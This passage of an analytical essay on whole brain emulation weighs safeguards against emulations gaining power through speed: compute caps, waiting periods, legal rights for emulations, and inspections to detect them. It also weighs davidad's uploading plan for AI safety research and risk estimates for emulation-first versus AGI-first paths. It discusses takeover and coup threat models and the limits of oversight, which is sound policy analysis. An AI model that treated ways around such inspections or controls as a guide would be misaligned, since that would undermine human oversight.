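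Capping computing power would be less intrusive. Governments could limit the operations per second that each person may use for themselves and all their copies (the present author's own suggestion). A cap of 10¹⁸ operations per second would hold djbinder's model to between one and about three times human speed. But if engineers could run the same mind on 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same cap would allow up to 1,000 times human speed. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as the software improved.

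People could also evade the cap by pooling their allowances, and regulators might not know whose allowance to count. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that it may be hard to say what counts as one digital mind when many instances of the same program run at once.

Another possibility, also the author's own, is to delay emulations' actions instead of slowing their thoughts. A law or company takeover that an emulation drafted might take effect only after 90 calendar days, giving slower people time to read it and object. Anyone could check whether a public decision had been delayed. The delay would be useless against a secret plot, and at S = 1,000 the emulation would have 246 subjective years to prepare answers to objections.

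### Wide access

If everybody could think equally fast, nobody would have a speed advantage. Bostrom and Shulman think everyone should at least get a wonderful life in a good future, including the option of becoming more than a biological human. They include faster thinking through uploading among the benefits.

Universal access is impossible with present hardware, because all the world's AI chips could run only about 2,000 emulations. A more realistic aim is to give courts, opposition parties and regulators emulated advisers as fast as the government's (again the author's own suggestion). Each would cost $350 million a year, so a rich country could afford several. The advisers could read a long bill overnight and warn slower people about its contents. But the government would probably control the budget and the data center, so it could cut off its critics when it most wanted to.

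If everyone could afford the hardware, criminals could also think fast. People who wanted to keep their bodies would be under pressure to upload to avoid falling behind. Feygin and colleagues worry that uploading might start as an option for the wealthy and become a necessity, and that people might then stop protecting the physical environment.

### Legal standing for emulations

An emulation that can refuse an order, leave its employer and go to court is harder to use in a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people own property, sign contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also suggests considering a right to leave a bad situation permanently. Such a right would bar an employer from responding to a resignation by loading a copy saved before the resignation.

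The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a narrower protection in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He would treat deleting an emulation's last copy as murder, because society would lose irreplaceable knowledge and experiences. If other copies exist, he thinks deletion is at worst like damaging property. This would do little to restrain an owner who wanted obedient workers, because the owner could keep one copy on a disk and delete every running copy that complained.

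Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough protection either, since one unusually compliant person could agree to bad conditions and be copied into an enormous underclass. Some rights also create new dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. If the state paid every emulation a basic income, whoever made the most copies could claim most of the money, so Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses the broader problem of mass-produced minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has.

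Property and contract rights seem worth granting to emulations early, because they mainly reduce the power of the emulations' owners. Rights that grow with the number of copies, such as votes and welfare payments, are much riskier.

### Can anyone see a breach, and who falls behind?

The table gives rough judgments of how each safeguard would fare.

| Safeguard | Could outsiders see a breach? | Would a country that obeyed fall behind? |
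|---|---|---|
| Careful choice of the first people | Hardly, unless they could examine the emulation | Slightly, because selection takes time |
| One vote per original person | Yes, if elections are open | No |
| Speed limit | Only with inspectors inside the computer | Yes, and by more as hardware gets cheaper |
| Cap on computing power (author's own) | Yes, while emulations need thousands of chips | Yes, for the same reason |
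| Waiting periods (author's own) | Yes, for public decisions | Slightly |
| Fast advisers for courts and opposition (author's own) | Yes, because they would complain | Probably not |
| Property and contract rights | Only if emulations can contact outsiders | Somewhat, because owners lose cheap labor |

An emulation that needs 20,000 H100s would be hard to hide, because the chips alone draw about 14 megawatts and someone has to supply the electricity and cooling. But it would also be hard to identify from outside. AI companies already run many data centers of that size or larger, and a computer running an emulation would look much like one running a language model. Inspectors would need access to the software or to reliable records of how the chips were used.

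Even that would become difficult as hardware shrank. If the number of chips per emulation halved every two years, 20,000 would fall to about 20 in two decades, few enough to fit in one cabinet. A successful distilled model could bring the number that low much sooner. An agreement would therefore be easiest to enforce in the early years of emulation, and countries would be wise to set up inspections before they urgently needed them.

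Countries would also lose least by obeying a limit to human speed at the beginning. If 1% of the world's chips ran emulations at S = 5, they would do as much thinking as 100 people, and no country would fall behind by giving that up. If emulations later did most of the work and the economy doubled every month, a country that held its emulations to human speed would soon be far poorer than its rivals. Joint inspection teams of the kind Shulman proposes might help hostile states trust each other, but they would have to be in place before one side pulled ahead.

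If AGI comes first, there would be less economic pressure to break a speed limit, since AI would do most jobs more cheaply than any emulation. The remaining temptation would be political and military, because a ruler might still want to think as fast as possible.

### Fast researchers as protection against AI

Speed could also protect people if the fast thinkers were AI safety researchers. Salamon's leader with four thousand subjective years to design precautions is one example. David Dalrymple (known as davidad) presented a more concrete plan at a 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarizes his talk on how people might achieve uploading if AGI were ten years away. He thought the plan might produce human uploads "before 2040, maybe even faster, given unlimited funding".

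Afterward, the LessWrong user jacobjacob organized the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* with davidad, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, an AI safety research institute. According to jacobjacob, the plan is attractive because it would simply run safety researchers faster, whereas other proposals would slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. People might also have better reasons to trust an uploaded human than an automated researcher built from a language model.

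davidad starts from how quickly people react. In so short a time, chemicals can't diffuse much farther than across a synapse, so the rest of the processing must be electrical, and it must take place at the cells' membranes. Proteins in the membranes control those electrical signals. He therefore wants to measure how densely many kinds of protein are packed along each neuron, as well as mapping the connections. He gives about a 70% chance that these proteins will be a serious obstacle, because nobody can yet label enough kinds at once. He also gives a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main group of cells, will cause trouble.

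He estimates that the microscopes needed to image a human central nervous system in ten years would cost $120 billion. The system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimeters, and expanding it elevenfold in each direction gives 1.9 cubic meters of gel. A microscope that images 10,000 cubic micrometers per second would need about six million years, so finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each.

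X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging for about $3 billion, but they can distinguish very few kinds of protein. They would be enough only if a synapse's shape reveals which proteins it contains. To check whether it does, researchers would still have to label proteins in samples from every area of the brain. At the same workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome said that scanning every synapse could cost less than $100 million, so the experts' estimates differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

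### Would the plan work?

One participant in the dialogue worries less about any single technology than about the cycle of experiment, scan, simulation and correction. If the simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the error might be in the software, the scan, the experiment or some process nobody had thought to measure. Researchers could waste years adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data.

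davidad's answer is to practise on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan produced the same activity. This would be a good test of the scanning method. But an organoid has no job to do, as jacobjacob points out, so the test would show less than uploading a worm and checking whether it still remembered where to find food.

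jacobjacob also asks about a shortcut, which is to train a large AI model to predict the activity of neurons. Thiergart fears that this might produce something powerful that only resembled a person and behaved unpredictably in new situations. davidad broadly agrees. He thinks the method would reveal more than training on words does, but still might not reproduce the person in circumstances that the training data didn't cover.

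Readers found a larger problem in davidad's argument from reaction times. Safety researchers spend weeks learning a subject rather than reacting within a second, and learning changes the brain in ways the argument leaves out. One reader gives the example of an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't form new long-term memories. It would know a great deal of string theory, but couldn't build new ideas on top of one another as the real Witten does.

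Another reader asks whether a mathematics prodigy, uploaded just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, could still solve the problems without forming lasting memories. The reader who mentioned Witten thinks this is possible, because the prodigy would have done much of the learning in the months of practice before the exam. But safety researchers have to master problems they have never studied, and an emulation without lasting memories couldn't do that.

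davidad concedes most of this. In the comments, he says that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They could still be useful if people can divide hard problems into pieces small enough to solve without remembering the rest, but he is very unsure about that. Even an upload that could learn would not, in his view, save the world, and this is part of the reason he no longer works on uploading.

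Even if the emulations could learn, they might not find a correct solution. One reader guesses that ordinary safety researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible but wrong solution, and that everyone would die when somebody used it. Others ask why a hundred years of work wouldn't teach the researchers to recognize their mistake. Nobody can settle this in advance, but on present chips, at S = 5, the hundred years of work would still take 20 calendar years.

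### The 2026 case against relying on emulations

djbinder gives further reasons for doubt in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The first is timing. AGI will probably arrive first, and emulation would take roughly another year even with AGI's help, so emulated researchers would miss the most dangerous period. They would also be expensive. A hundred of them at S = 5 would cost $35 billion a year and do about as much thinking as 500 people, whom a government could hire for around $200 million.

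djbinder also doubts that the emulation would be a good enough copy. Slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". A team that wanted reliable safety research would have to test for this over months of experience, using up some of the time it hoped to gain.

Even a perfect copy might not deserve the trust that people placed in the original, because no human has ever lived as software, able to run at several times normal speed and make copies of themselves. djbinder adds that engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a living brain, and will have tested it far more. That comparison is less convincing for emulations, because their operators could also record every neuron. But those records might be hard to interpret, whereas people have long experience of judging one another's behavior. One participant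 in the 2023 dialogue hopes that any emulations that went wrong would do so in familiar human ways. The argument for trusting emulations weakens if operators edit them to make them more intelligent, because they would then be less like ordinary people.

djbinder considers whether an emulation could at least serve as a specimen of human values for AI designers to study. Researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a great deal about human values from what people have written. One person's brain might also be a poor guide to everyone else's values.

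The plan looks best if governments have halted AI and need something useful to do before the halt collapses. djbinder works out how much earlier spending would help. Suppose the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of finishing in time by about

hΔe^(−hT).

The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). djbinder estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months out of 12, so the gain is at most 0.9%, and 0.3% is more realistic. djbinder gives a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful during it, and assumes that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying 0.3%, 1% and ten percentage points gives a reduction in risk of three in a million.

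All these inputs are guesses, and three in a million isn't obviously negligible. For a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, three in a million amounts to 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 per life. djbinder still thinks the money would probably do more good elsewhere, and the estimate would be much worse for anyone who thinks emulation research might also make AGI arrive sooner.

### One dangerous transition or two

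80,000 Hours, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, points out that people might still build more capable AI after an emulation project succeeds. Humanity would then have to survive the arrival of emulations and later of AGI, and the total risk could be higher than if AGI had come first.

Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AGI comes first, e the chance of catastrophe from emulations if they come first, and b the chance of catastrophe from AGI after that. Emulation first is safer only if

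(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a.

If emulated researchers cut the risk from AGI from 20% to 10%, developing emulations first reduces the total risk only if emulations themselves carry a risk below about 11%. If they cut it only to 18%, the limit is about 2.4%. These percentages are illustrative and leave out any danger from emulations that arrive after AGI. Safe AGI could help people manage that danger, and *3. Uploading* expresses a similar hope.

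80,000 Hours also gives some reasons to expect e to be low. People understand human minds better than they understand AI, emulations would probably begin with human motives, and successes with simple animals would give some warning. But human motives include cruelty and ambition. A small speedup might make e low, but it would also limit how much AI safety research the emulations could do, and a larger speedup would give someone more power to abuse.

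### Hastening, delaying or ignoring emulation

The case for hastening emulation depends on several assumptions. Foresight Institute lists three: AGI isn't extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the effort wouldn't create other serious risks or ethical problems. The emulations would also have to learn properly, stay trustworthy and reduce the danger from AGI by more than the danger they added. The case is stronger for people who think AI is very dangerous, because a larger risk gives emulations more to reduce.

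The case for delay needs fewer assumptions. One sufficient reason would be that partial results would help AI companies before anyone finished an emulation, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues. Another would be that fast emulations are worse than AI. *3. Uploading* suggests that uploading without safe AI is more likely to end badly than AI without uploading. Delay must also be possible, and its benefits must outweigh the larger hardware overhang that would build up in the meantime.

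Someone can favor delaying some brain research and speeding up the rest. A commenter on the net-harmful post wants a complete map of an animal's brain because it could show how brains produce drives such as compassion, which might help designers give AI a good character. These drives depend on a few thousand groups of neurons, and laboratories now describe about ten a year, so the work would take centuries without a map. The post's author doubts that anyone can reliably tell which research will help safety more than it helps AI companies. The commenter suggests that the two may disagree mainly about whether to put more effort into postponing AGI or making it safe.

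Ignoring emulation as a way of making AI safe is reasonable for someone who expects AGI within a decade or two and thinks ordinary research budgets won't change which comes first. The evidence from 2026 supports this position better than it supports a crash program, at least while AI development continues. But this doesn't justify delaying rules for emulations. If the first human emulation follows AGI by only a year or so, governments that wait for AGI would have only about a year to decide who may vote, what owners may do to an emulation and how inspectors would find one.
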